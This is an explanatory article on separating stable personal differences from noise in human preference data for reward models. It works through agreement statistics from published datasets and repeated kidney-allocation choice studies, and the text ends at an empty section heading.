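# How much disagreement in human preference data is stable personal difference and how much is noise

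## Why disagreement alone cannot reveal lasting preferences

Human preference data are records of people's judgments about which of two AI responses is better. Companies that build chatbots collect these judgments and train their models on them, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The people who judge, called raters, often disagree about the same pair of responses. Some of the disagreement comes from lasting differences in what they want, such as one rater's lasting preference for short answers. The rest comes from haste, tiredness, a passing mood, or a choice between two responses that are about equally good. A count of votes looks the same either way, so researchers need more data to tell the two apart, and the most direct way to get it is to have the same person judge the same pair again.

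### From a comparison to a reward model

In a preference comparison, a person compares two responses to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of many chatbots. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The user preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. Many interfaces record only the choice. Others also record how strong the preference is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, participants had five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better".

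These records train a reward model, a program that gives any response to any prompt a numerical score. Developers often build one by taking a language model and replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number. The usual link between scores and votes is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If response A scores d points more than response B, the chance that a rater picks A is

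1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises a response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The developer then trains the chatbot to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

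Suppose 60% of raters chose A. For that pair taken alone, A's best-fitting lead is the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41 points. The lead depends only on the 60%, so it would be the same whether every rater mildly favoured A or the raters were split into two camps with fixed preferences.

### Why the kind of disagreement matters

The right response to a split vote depends on what produced it. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, distinguish three options: a developer can treat the split as noise and average it away, serve different people differently, or ask again in another form, such as one that lets raters abstain. Personalizing a chatbot to noise fits it to a rater's passing mood, and averaging over a lasting split overrules the minority every time.

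Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a hypothetical case in which a majority overrules a minority. A company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers. Most of them come from high-income families and prefer responses that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. This helps the majority slightly but does much more harm to the students who needed the information.

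The distinction between lasting differences and noise matters even to a developer shipping one model for everybody. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard reward-model training ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. If all raters share the same underlying scores and differ only through Bradley–Terry noise, that ranking is correct. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can be wrong when the differences are lasting, using an example with summaries of three lengths. A third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third swap the scores for long and short. The last third value the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. On average, the long and short summaries are worth 1.33 each and the medium one is worth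 1, yet the Borda count ranks the medium one first because each vote counts the same however strong the preference.

Shirali and colleagues note that even when people have lasting differences in preference, a single policy may be preferable to separate chatbots where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

### Where disagreement comes from

A stable individual difference is a difference between people's judgments that persists when they judge again. Occasion noise is the variation in one person's judgments of the same item from one time to another. It arises when raters lose concentration, click without reading, tire in a long session, or arrive in a different mood, or when the last response they read makes the next one look good.

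Near-ties, pairs so close in value to the rater that the choice is almost arbitrary, add to the noise. The Bradley–Terry formula allows for them, since the chance of choosing either response approaches 50% as their scores converge. When participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged 75 pairs a second time, they chose the same response in 73.9% of the cases where they had first called it much better, but in only 58.6% of those where they had called it slightly better.

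Errors from inattention don't become rarer as the gap between the responses widens. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) therefore assumes a constant 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Half of those random answers are correct by chance, so raters choose wrongly 5% of the time even on the clearest pairs. Two raters with the same taste would then disagree on 9.5% of such pairs.

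Some raters have no opinion, and survey researchers call their answers non-attitudes. A constructed preference is a little more substantial. The person forms it when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind, and might form a different one next week. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that both are common in judgments about values, but they don't treat constructed preferences as worthless. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and a developer can defensibly train on it, even though that person would give two different answers in 37.5% of repeat tests.

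Raters also read the question differently. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, raters are asked which response is more helpful, and one looks for information, another for emotional support and a third for steps to act on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that raters may also prefer a longer response because it appears more helpful, or reward confidence in a wrong answer. People can do these things every time, so repeating the question cannot distinguish a consistent misreading from a stable preference. A misread question calls for clearer instructions, whereas a real difference in values may call for personalization. To find misreadings, researchers have to interview raters about how they understood the criteria, or compare patterns of answers across groups.

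Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a vote but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, the day of the week, the criterion the rater used or a random mistake. The effects of these factors can't be told apart in pooled votes.

### Two populations with the same disagreement

Two imaginary populations of raters compare the same two responses, A and B. In the settled population, 60% of people always choose A and 40% always choose B. In the wavering population, each person chooses A with probability 0.6, independently each time.

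Two people drawn at random from the settled population disagree when one belongs to the A camp and the other to the B camp, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. Two people from the wavering population disagree when one happens to pick A and the other B, which also has a probability of 0.48. Adding more raters won't distinguish the two populations, because both would still show 60% for A and 48% disagreement.

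When asked the same question twice, people in the settled population never contradict themselves, while those in the wavering population do so 48% of the time, exactly as often as they disagree with a stranger.

Saravanan and colleagues prove that this ambiguity exists for anonymous forced choices, meaning votes with no record of who cast them and no option to abstain. Such votes determine the overall lean towards A but leave the rest open, within limits that the researchers derive exactly. For a 60/40 split, lasting differences could account for none of the disagreement, all of it, or anything between. Up to 80% of the answers could come from people with no preference who chose by coin toss, if the remaining 20% all favoured A. When two populations produce the same votes, any test based on those votes will be wrong at least half the time about one of them, however large the dataset.

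### The stable share

The general calculation needs only a few lines. Let person i choose A with probability qᵢ, and let p be the average of qᵢ over everyone. For two different people i and j, the chance of disagreement is

qᵢ(1 − qⱼ) + (1 − qᵢ)qⱼ.

Averaged over random pairs of people, this comes to 2p(1 − p). For one person who answers twice, the chance of two different answers is 2qᵢ(1 − qᵢ), and the average over people is 2E[qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)], where E stands for the average. Multiplied out, that is 2p − 2E[qᵢ²]. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so E[qᵢ²] = p² + Var(qᵢ), and disagreement within a person becomes

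2p(1 − p) − 2Var(qᵢ).

The gap between the two kinds of disagreement is therefore 2Var(qᵢ), where Var(qᵢ) is the variance of people's tendencies. Saravanan and colleagues prove the same identity on a different scale. They score A as +1 and B as −1, so their measure of persistent disagreement is 4Var(qᵢ), and the gap is half of that measure.

Dividing the gap by the disagreement between people gives the stable share, the fraction of disagreement that stable individual differences account for:

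stable share = 1 − (disagreement within a person) / (disagreement between people).

It also equals the correlation between a person's first and second answers to the question. The table shows it for the settled and wavering populations and for two others that also choose A 60% of the time.

| Population | Two people disagree | One person gives two different answers | Stable share |
|---|---|---|---|
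| Settled: 60% always choose A, 40% always B | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Wavering: everyone chooses A with probability 0.6 | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| Leaning: half choose A with probability 0.8, half with probability 0.4 | 48% | 40% | 17% |
| Mostly indifferent: 20% always choose A, 80% toss a coin | 48% | 40% | 17% |

A low stable share can easily mislead, as the leaning population shows. Half of its members favour A by four to one and the other half lean towards B. Most people would call that a real difference in taste, yet the stable share is only 17%. That figure describes single answers to a single question, which are noisy. A developer who collected many answers from each person could still learn who leans which way.

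The leaning and mostly indifferent populations also give identical results on every measure in the table, although one consists of people with mild opinions and the other mostly of people with none. Repeating questions can't distinguish the two, but letting people abstain or declare a tie can. Saravanan and colleagues show that researchers need both repeats and abstentions to fully describe a population's preferences. In their simulations, a rule for deciding whether to average, personalize or ask again was right at close to chance level when based only on anonymous votes, and reliably right when based on both kinds of extra data. They generated the simulated data from their own proofs, so this result confirms the algebra but doesn't show how real raters behave.

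Response times offer a way to separate stable differences from noise without asking anyone the same question twice. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a model from psychology in which evidence for one option builds up until it crosses a threshold, so strong preferences produce quick choices. Under that model, people with firm but opposing preferences would answer faster than people who waver. However, the paper's method estimates the average strength of preference across people, not the share of disagreement that is stable. It also assumes that all raters have the same threshold, and it was tested only on simulated data and on choices between payments at different times. The standard datasets of AI comparisons don't yet record response times.

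### What the calculation assumes

The formula holds only if a person's two answers are independent given that person's own tendency. If someone gives both answers in the same irritable mood, the answers will match too often, and the calculation will count the mood as a lasting preference. It will also count a habit of always clicking the response on the left as a lasting preference if the two responses keep their positions. Shuffling the positions makes the habit count as noise.

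Memory also makes the stable share look larger than it is. If half of the wavering population remember their first answers and repeat them, disagreement within a person drops from 48% to 24%, and the stable share appears to be 50% when it is actually zero. Researchers often run this risk. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) studied repeated labels in language research, where people sort texts into categories such as offensive or not offensive. They found 56 papers that reported how consistent individual labelers were. In most of the papers that gave enough detail, labelers gave their repeat labels in the same session. In their own experiment, Abercrombie and colleagues waited two weeks.

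Waiting longer between sessions can cause the opposite error, because people may really change their minds. If 10% of the settled population switch sides between sessions, in equal numbers each way, the calculation gives a stable share of 79%, although everyone held a firm view on both days. Abercrombie and colleagues cite one study in which consistency fell steadily as the gap increased from one week to two weeks to a month. Both fading memory and real change would produce that decline, and researchers cannot distinguish between them using only one gap.

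Both kinds of disagreement must also be measured on the same people and the same items. Suppose a team finds that people disagree with each other 30% of the time across a whole dataset. To save money, it then repeats only the contested pairs, where people contradict themselves 40% of the time. The formula would give a stable share of minus 33%. Similarly, if only the most diligent raters provide repeat answers, the estimate leaves out the other raters' noise and the stable share comes out too high.

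## Agreement rates in preference datasets

Few preference datasets include questions that the same person answered twice. Their makers usually publish inter-rater agreement, which is how often two different people give the same judgment on the same item. This is only half of what is needed to calculate the stable share of disagreement, but it shows how much disagreement there is to explain. Two people comparing the same AI responses typically agree between 60% and 80% of the time. The figure depends on which people and which pairs the researchers counted, and how they treated ties.

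### Percent agreement in four early projects

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI hired raters to compare two summaries of a Reddit post and mark on a nine-point scale how sure they were that one was better. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), raters ranked four to nine responses to each prompt.

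For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model. At each turn they chose the more helpful of two responses or, if their task was to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. For *AlpacaFarm* (2023), Dubois, Li and colleagues built a system that uses language models to imitate human raters, and collected human choices to test it against.

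| Project | Who agreed with whom | Ties | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Two hired raters | Omitted if either person was indifferent | 72% |
| Same project, one model's summaries only | Two researchers | Omitted | 73% |
| Same project, one model's summaries only | A hired rater and a researcher | Omitted | 77% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Two raters who produced training data | Not stated with the rate | 72.6% |
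| Same project | Two raters from a separate group | Not stated with the rate | 77.3% |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | A crowdworker and a researcher | None in the dataset | About 63% |
| Dubois and colleagues | A crowdworker and the majority of three others | Forced choice | 66% |

These rates depend a good deal on how hard the pairs are. In the summarization project, OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same model, and about 80% when one came from a model and the other from a person. When two summaries are about equally good, personal taste may matter more, but noise does too. On comparisons that the researchers had discussed, they agreed about 95% of the time. A conversation shouldn't change a stable preference so easily, so many of the original disagreements may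 have come from something one person had missed, though some of the added agreement could also come from colleagues deferring to each other.

Agreement rates also depend on how raters are hired. OpenAI kept only summarization raters who agreed often enough with its researchers, and Dubois and colleagues kept the 16 of 34 candidates who agreed with the researchers more than 70% of the time. Screening for agreement excludes careless people, but also careful people with unusual tastes. Anthropic instead spot-checked its crowdworkers' writing and let them decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, which may partly explain its lower rate. Leaving out the summarization raters with low agreement rates didn't improve OpenAI's reward model.

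The AlpacaFarm figure is slightly higher than the agreement between two individuals would be, because it measures agreement with a majority of three, which makes fewer mistakes than one person does. If every rater had the same chance of picking the better response, 66% agreement with a majority would correspond to about 62% agreement between two individuals.

Dubois and colleagues also wanted their simulated raters to disagree as much as real ones. They used 13 simulated raters to represent differences between people, and reversed a random 25% of the choices to represent each person's inconsistency. A single choice departed from the majority 43% of the time with the reversals and 26% without them, compared with 35% for humans. Because this check covers only total disagreement, a simulator with more varied raters and fewer reversals might have matched the humans just as well.

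The raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* who judged pairs again after three days chose the same response 68.0% of the time overall, which is within the range of the table's agreement rates between different people. Because they judged different material from the raters in the table, the comparison can't show what share of disagreement is stable personal difference.

### Correcting for chance

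An agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often people would match by chance. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier OpenAI project, raters picked the best of four texts. On Reddit summaries, a rater and a researcher made the same choice 38% of the time. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 72% for choices between two texts, because random choices match 25% of the time with four texts and 50% with two.

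Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when people match no more often than they would by chance. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had graduate students relabel 720 pairs from Anthropic's dataset, with two students per pair. The students preferred response A 43% of the time, preferred B 37% of the time, and had no preference 20% of the time. Two people choosing labels at random in those proportions would match 36% of the time (0.43² + 0.37² + 0.20² = 0.36). The students matched 59% of the time, so kappa is (0.59 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) = 0.36. Dsouza and Kovatchev report 0.40 because they used a weighted kappa, which penalizes a disagreement between A and B more than one between A and no preference.

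For two equally popular options, expected agreement is 50%, so 72% agreement gives a kappa of 0.44 and 63% gives 0.26.

Kappa can be very low when raters give almost every item the same answer. Two people checking test materials for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when a chatbot should use what it remembers about someone's preferences, agreed on 97.75% of items in one check. Because they accepted almost everything, chance alone would have produced 97.77% agreement, and kappa was −0.010. Their high agreement is therefore not evidence that they could agree on which items to reject.

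Agreement can be at "chance" level in this formula even when nobody answers at random. In both the settled and the wavering population, two people agree 52% of the time, which equals the expected agreement of 0.6² + 0.4². Kappa is therefore zero in both, even though everybody in the settled population has a firm preference.

### Ties, slight preferences and discarded answers

Researchers can get very different agreement rates from the same answers, depending on how they count ties. Dsouza and Kovatchev counted two students as agreeing only if they gave the same label, which produced a rate of 59%. If a student with no preference counts as agreeing with anyone, the rate rises to 81%. OpenAI's summarization rule, which leaves out any pair where either person was indifferent, would give about 72%, judging by the label frequencies Dsouza and Kovatchev report. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench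 and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which compares human and AI judges of chatbots, calculates agreement both with and without tie votes.

The strength of the preferences matters as well. Anthropic kept a comparison only if the crowdworker's preference was stronger than the weakest option on the scale. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, show how much slight preferences contribute to disagreement. They analysed individual answers from two datasets:

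- **MultiPref** has about 10,000 pairs, each with four raters, who could declare a tie or call one response slightly or significantly better.
- **HelpSteer2**, from the chip company NVIDIA, has about 12,000 pairs and three to five raters for each. They scored each response separately from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues inferred their preferences from the difference.

A pair counts as "diverging" here if raters disagreed about which response was better, unless every rating was a tie or a slight preference. This applied to 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Raters had significant, rather than slight, preferences for opposite responses on 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Agreement between raters, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

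The share of diverging pairs rises with the number of raters, so it isn't comparable with the disagreement rate between two people. If each rater has a 90% chance of choosing the more popular response, two raters disagree on 18% of pairs, but a group of four has at least one dissenter on 34%.

Agreement rates rise most when researchers discard answers after collecting them. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), NVIDIA and its vendor removed raters who often disagreed with the others and kept only the three closest scores for each response. They discarded about half of all annotations, and kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected direct comparisons of the same responses, with three strengths of preference in each direction and no option for a tie. Kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw answers to 0.843 after they kept the three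 most similar answers per pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those were far apart. It reached 0.878 after they also removed pairs whose average rounded to zero.

Some of that rise is automatic. If five people choose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three will pick the same one, so keeping only the three most similar answers produces perfect agreement even though the choices were random.

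In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a kappa of 0.890 for 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 raters, after similar filtering. They credit strict recruitment, quality control and the removal of outliers. They say large disagreement suggests that a task was too subjective or that raters missed something important, so the removed pairs include some of those most likely to reveal lasting differences in taste. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, that the largest human preference datasets released for models in recent years come from this NVIDIA series. Researchers who want to study personal taste in these datasets need the unfiltered answers.

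Smaller recent studies give rates in the usual range. In *TaP* (2025), human raters agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs, while AI raters agreed with each other on more than 90%. *SHARD* (2026) had three crowdworkers judge each of 50 pairs for helpfulness, with ties allowed, and found a kappa of 0.48. *SHARD* plays down the disagreement because all three people chose different labels for only one pair. But that requires one person to pick A, one to pick B and one to declare a tie, so three people who never used the tie option could not all differ, however much they disagreed.

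### Reading the disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues argue that most of the disagreement they found reflects individual tastes rather than mistakes, and that it is wrong to treat dissenting answers as simple noise. They read samples of diverging pairs and sorted them by cause, sometimes giving one pair several causes. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, and outright errors in the responses were a factor in 14% and 24%. Formatting and ambiguous prompts were also common causes.

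Their reading shows what the raters had to choose between, but not that the same rater would favour the long answer again next week. Someone with no settled view on length might pick the long answer in the morning and the short one in the afternoon, and the researchers would still put the pair under "verbosity". Assigning causes also took some judgment, since the researchers' own kappa for it was just under 0.6.

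Dsouza and Kovatchev's students also rated every response separately, on a different occasion. If some pairs consistently divided people, the same pairs should have produced disagreement in both formats, but the correlation between disagreement in the two formats was only 0.2. Students' comparisons matched the preferences implied by their own ratings just 60% of the time. The change of format makes this an imperfect repeat test, but the students don't appear to have had firm preferences about each pair.

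### How many raters a reliable average needs

Researchers can divide the variance in numerical ratings by source into parts called variance components. The intraclass correlation is the fraction of the total variance that comes from some responses being generally rated higher than others. It is 1 if all raters agree on each response's score, and close to 0 if one person's score doesn't help predict another's.

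Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, measured agreement between raters on 100 conversations from PRISM. Each of the 94 participants they kept either read the responses or heard them in a synthetic voice, then rated them from 1 to 100 on a slider that hid the number. About nine people rated each response. The intraclass correlation for a single rater was 0.241 for text and 0.312 for audio, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By a common convention, values below 0.5 are poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, and 0.75 to 0.9 good.

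An average of several ratings is more reliable than one rating. Reliability here means the fraction of variation in a measurement that would reappear if someone repeated it. If a single rating has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

The reliability of nine averaged text ratings is 9 × 0.241 / (1 + 8 × 0.241) = 2.169 / 2.928 = 0.74. Broukhim and colleagues therefore describe the reliability of nine raters as nearly good for text and good for audio. Moderate reliability takes three raters for audio but four for text, where three reach only 0.49.

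Even a fairly reliable average rating may apply only to the conditions in which the ratings were collected. Broukhim and colleagues compared the average ratings of readers and listeners, and the two groups preferred the same response in just 53 of the 100 conversations.

### What averaging removes

The Spearman–Brown formula works for any kind of repeated measurement, but its result means something different depending on whether the repeats come from one rater or many. Averaging one rater's repeated answers cancels only noise, whereas averaging across many raters also cancels their personal tastes.

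To see why, suppose that a rating is the sum of three independent parts: the general quality of the response, the rater's lasting taste for or against it, and occasion noise. Call their variances Q, T and E. (Some people also score everything high or low, which this example ignores.) Different raters have different tastes, so an average over n of them shrinks taste and noise together, and its reliability is

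Q / (Q + (T + E)/n).

Asking one person k times shrinks only the noise. The taste is the same every time, so it becomes part of what the average measures:

(Q + T) / (Q + T + E/k).

Broukhim and colleagues' text result fits Q = 0.24. The remaining 0.76 is divided between taste and noise in an unknown proportion, and the table shows three possible splits.

| How the other 0.76 divides | Correlation between two people | Reliability of nine people's average | Correlation between one person's two answers | Reliability of one person's nine-answer average |
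|---|---|---|---|---|
| All noise | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Half taste, half noise | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| All taste | 0.24 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The columns for different people have the same values in every row, so a team would need repeated answers from the same people to tell which row describes its data.

Several results seem to show that people want the same things. For InstructGPT, for example, OpenAI divided its raters into five groups and trained each reward model on four of them. The models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of raters in the held-out group 69.6% of the time. The small drop is good evidence that the reward model wasn't fitted to a few people's quirks. But each model learned from a mixture of raters, so opposing tastes could have cancelled out in training.

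*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether chatbots respect their users' autonomy, compares an AI judge, OpenAI's o3, with 468 crowdworkers. The judge agreed with the average human score more closely (0.583, where 1 is perfect agreement) than individual people agreed with the average of the others (0.320). The paper presents this as support for using AI judges, and it does support using them to predict the average. But a person with firm but unusual tastes and a person who wasn't paying attention would both do badly on the same test.

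*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of where to put advertisements in chatbot responses, is the clearest example of a highly reproducible average. It used 258 conversations and placed an advertisement before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it, with or without a "sponsored" label. Twelve students and researchers compared the versions in pairs and answered six questions about each pair, including which version they preferred overall. They tended to prefer the advertisement after the answer when it was labelled and late in the answer when it was not.

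To test whether this pattern was reproducible, Ai and colleagues repeatedly split the conversations into two random halves. They estimated the popularity of the four positions in each half with a Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties, then correlated the two sets of scores. They used Spearman–Brown to correct for each half being smaller than the whole. This correction raises a correlation of 0.95, for instance, to 0.97. The average reliability over 100 splits was 0.975 with the label and 0.966 without it.

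These numbers mean that another batch of similar conversations would produce nearly the same ranking of positions. Each half contained 129 conversations, with 774 comparisons for each labelling condition, enough to average out one person's liking for early advertisements or a careless click. However, the researchers split the data by conversation rather than by annotator. If half of the annotators preferred advertisements at the end and the other half disliked them there, both halves of the data would contain about the same mixture of opinions, and the scores would still match.

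Individual answers were much harder to predict. A model that Ai and colleagues trained on the human choices correctly predicted the answer, including ties, for 50.5% of new comparisons with the "sponsored" label and 55.8% without it. Either taste or noise could explain the errors. The benchmark's 18,576 judgments work out to exactly one per question per pair, so they can't show how often two annotators would agree or whether one annotator would repeat an answer.

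## Kidney allocation choices repeated over two weeks

Estimating how much disagreement is stable requires asking the same people the same question more than once, and two studies of kidney allocation did this. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney, and showed them some pairs of patients up to 20 times over two weeks. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) did much the same with far more people in *Moral Change or Noise?*. Both teams were testing an assumption behind proposals to train AI systems on people's moral choices, which usually treat a single answer from each person as that person's view.

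Choices between imaginary kidney patients are easier to study than choices between chatbot responses. Each patient is described by a short list of facts, so researchers can reorder the facts without changing the options, and can estimate how much each fact matters to each participant.

### Three experiments

Boerstler and colleagues ran two experiments, one describing patients by four features and the other by five. Keswani and colleagues used eight.

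| | Four features | Five features | Eight features |
|---|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 30 | 82 | 1,410 |
| People analysed | 19 | 52 | 404 |
| Sessions per person | Up to 10 | Up to 10 | 3 to 5 |
| Choices per session | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Appearances of each repeated pair per session | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The features included years of life gained from the transplant, number of dependents, years on the waiting list, obesity, alcohol use and past crimes. Every experiment had six repeated pairs. Most of the other pairs were random combinations of features.

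Boerstler and colleagues designed three of their repeated pairs to be uncontroversial and three to divide people. Keswani and colleagues varied the number of trade-offs in theirs. In two pairs, one patient was better on seven features and the other on one. In another two, each patient was better on two features and the rest were equal. In the last two, each patient was better on four.

To stop people from recognizing the repeated pairs, both teams shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients between left and right. Each session also contained two attention checks with an obvious answer. In the eight-feature experiment, for example, one patient would gain no years of life and was certain to reject the kidney. The teams threw out sessions in which someone failed a check. In the five-feature experiment, people also had to confirm every choice in a pop-up window. On the repeated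 pairs, they went back to change their choice less than 2% of the time, so they rarely noticed a wrong click.

Many people dropped out. Boerstler and colleagues analysed only those who had answered at least 300 questions. Keswani and colleagues analysed only those with at least three valid sessions, 29% of the people they recruited. Those who stayed may well have been more careful than the average rater.

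### Measuring response stability

Both papers report response stability, the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that match their more common answer. Someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten has a stability of 80%, whether that is patient A or patient B. The minimum is 50%, because one of the two answers must come up at least half the time.

The measure makes people look too consistent when they have answered only a few times. Suppose someone decides by tossing a coin. Two tosses match half the time, so their average stability after two answers is 75%. It falls to 66% after six answers, 62% after ten and 59% after twenty. People saw each repeated pair six to ten times in the eight-feature experiment and up to 20 times in the five-feature experiment, so the same behaviour would look slightly more stable in the eight-feature experiment.

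If a person's stability is 80%, meaning they give their usual answer 80% of the time, two of their answers differ 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, not 20%, because they differ whenever one is the usual answer and the other isn't. The papers' figures for how often people "changed" their answers are therefore lower than the within-person disagreement needed to calculate the stable share.

### How often people changed their answers

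In the five-feature experiment, people on average gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the uncontroversial pairs and between 85.8% and 87.9% of the time on the controversial pairs. Some people always gave the same answer to a controversial pair, while others split their answers evenly. Only five of the 52 people were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

The four-feature choices were easier. Boerstler and colleagues designed three pairs to be controversial, but only one met their criterion that the more popular patient receive less than 75% of answers. Average stability on that pair was 89.7%. According to the paper's abstract, people changed their answers to controversial pairs about 10–18% of the time, but the averages for individual pairs in its tables range only from 10.3% to 14.2%.

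Keswani and colleagues found that people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. People were most consistent on the two pairs in which one patient was better on seven features, but even there they changed their answers more often than on the uncontroversial pairs of the five-feature experiment. This may be partly because the other patient still had one advantage, which in one of the pairs was gaining 15 years of life rather than the first patient's 10.

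### The stable share for three controversial pairs

Boerstler and colleagues' published averages are enough to estimate the share of disagreement that is stable, though they don't calculate it themselves. In one pair, patient A would gain 25 years of life and patient B 20. A had more dependents and a healthier weight, while B had waited longer and would be able to work more hours. People chose A 63.2% of the time, so two different people would disagree about 2 × 0.632 × 0.368 = 46.5% of the time.

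If m is the average stability and SD is its standard deviation across people, the average chance that one person gives two different answers is

2(m − m² − SD²).

Here m is 0.858 and SD is 0.141, which gives 2 × (0.858 − 0.736 − 0.020) = 20.4%. This is slightly too low because the formula includes pairings of an answer with itself, which always match. The 52 people gave 5,544 answers to the six repeated pairs, or about 18 per person per pair. Multiplying by 18/17 corrects for this and raises the figure to 21.6%. The stable share is then 1 − 21.6/46.5, or 54%.

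The table applies the same steps to all three controversial pairs.

| Years of life gained by A and B | Answers for A and B | Average stability (SD) | Two people disagree | One person gives two different answers | Stable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and 20 | 63.2% and 36.8% | 85.8% (14.1) | 46.5% | 21.6% | 54% |
| 10 and 20 | 52.9% and 47.1% | 86.4% (14.4) | 49.8% | 20.5% | 59% |
| 5 and 10 | 71.9% and 28.1% | 87.9% (14.5) | 40.4% | 18.1% | 55% |

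A little over half of the disagreement about these pairs comes from lasting differences between people, and the rest comes from people contradicting themselves. If a team asked each person about the 25-and-20 pair five times and averaged the answers, the average would have a reliability of about 85% by the Spearman–Brown formula.

These estimates are approximate because the percentages for A and B pool all answers, so someone who finished ten sessions counts for more than someone who finished five, and the correction treats everyone as having answered 18 times. With only 52 people, the differences between the rows are too small to interpret. If people recognized a pair despite the shuffling and repeated their earlier answer, the true stable share is lower than estimated.

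On uncontroversial pairs, by contrast, only 0.3% to 0.8% of answers went to the less popular patient. If even one of the 52 participants had always chosen that patient, the figure would have been about 2%, so probably no one consistently disagreed with the majority on these pairs. The few dissenting answers were most likely slips by people who otherwise agreed with it.

### What predicts a changed answer

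Haste doesn't explain the changes. In the five-feature experiment, excluding quick answers didn't make people look more consistent. Average stability was 93.1% for all answers to repeated pairs and 92.1% for those that took at least nine seconds. People also took longer when they departed from their usual answer on a controversial pair. For the pair with 10 and 20 years of life gained, unusual answers took an average of 13.7 seconds and usual ones 9.1 seconds. Echenique and colleagues' response-time model predicts this pattern, since weak preferences produce slow choices.

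The number of features that differ also doesn't explain stability on its own. The patients in one uncontroversial pair differed on all five features, as in the controversial pairs, yet average stability on that pair was 99.0%.

Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices, scoring each patient as a weighted total of the patient's features. The best predictor of a person's consistency was the gap between the two patients' scores under that person's own weights. On controversial pairs, people were more consistent when this gap was larger, with a correlation of 0.43. A pair that divides the public can therefore be an easy choice for one person and a near-tie for another.

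Keswani and colleagues also found that people were less consistent on pairs whose two options scored nearly the same under their own weights. People who responded more slowly or took more features into account were slightly less consistent. The researchers measured the spread of a person's weights with entropy, which is 0 for someone who uses only one feature and 0.69 for someone who uses two equally. In their regression, an increase from 0 to 0.69 is associated with a drop in stability of about 8 percentage points.

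Boerstler and colleagues conclude that instability isn't just random noise, because it is related to how people think about the choice. Part of that relationship may come from how they calculated the predictors. If someone answers at random, a model fitted to the answers will give every feature a small weight, so every pair looks like a close call and no feature stands out. That person would then score high on both difficulty and number of features. Boerstler and colleagues reduced this problem by scaling everyone's weights to the same overall size, and still found that instability was linked to how close the choice was.

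In any case, noise can have a cause and still be noise, as it does in near-ties.

### Comparing models of the same person

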